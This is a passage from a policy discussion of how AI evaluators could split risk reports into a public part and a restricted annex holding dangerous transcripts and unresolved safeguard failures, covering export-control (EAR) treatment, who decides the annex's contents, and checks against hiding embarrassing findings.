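Rasser's agency would issue both public and classified risk assessments, and evaluators could split their own reports in a similar way. They would publish the scores, methods and conclusions, and put dangerous transcripts and details of safeguards that still fail in an annex shared only with people who need that information.

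Separating the public part from the annex fits the EAR well, because the public part can qualify for the exclusion even though the annex doesn't. The annex then needs the ordinary license analysis, and much of its content will be EAR99.

If the evaluator decides what goes into the annex, the rest of the report stays excluded throughout. If the developer can move any finding there, the evaluator can't rely on the exclusion for any finding until the developer has finished choosing. A contract can avoid this by specifying the annex's contents in advance, for example unpatched software flaws and laboratory steps for listed pathogens, and by letting the evaluator or a neutral expert decide disputed cases.

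Evaluators would also have to avoid putting findings in the annex merely because they are embarrassing. California's rule on redactions is a good model. If the public part describes what kind of material is in the annex and why, readers can at least ask whether the reason makes sense. An independent expert allowed to read the annex could then confirm publicly that it supports the conclusions, without revealing the method.
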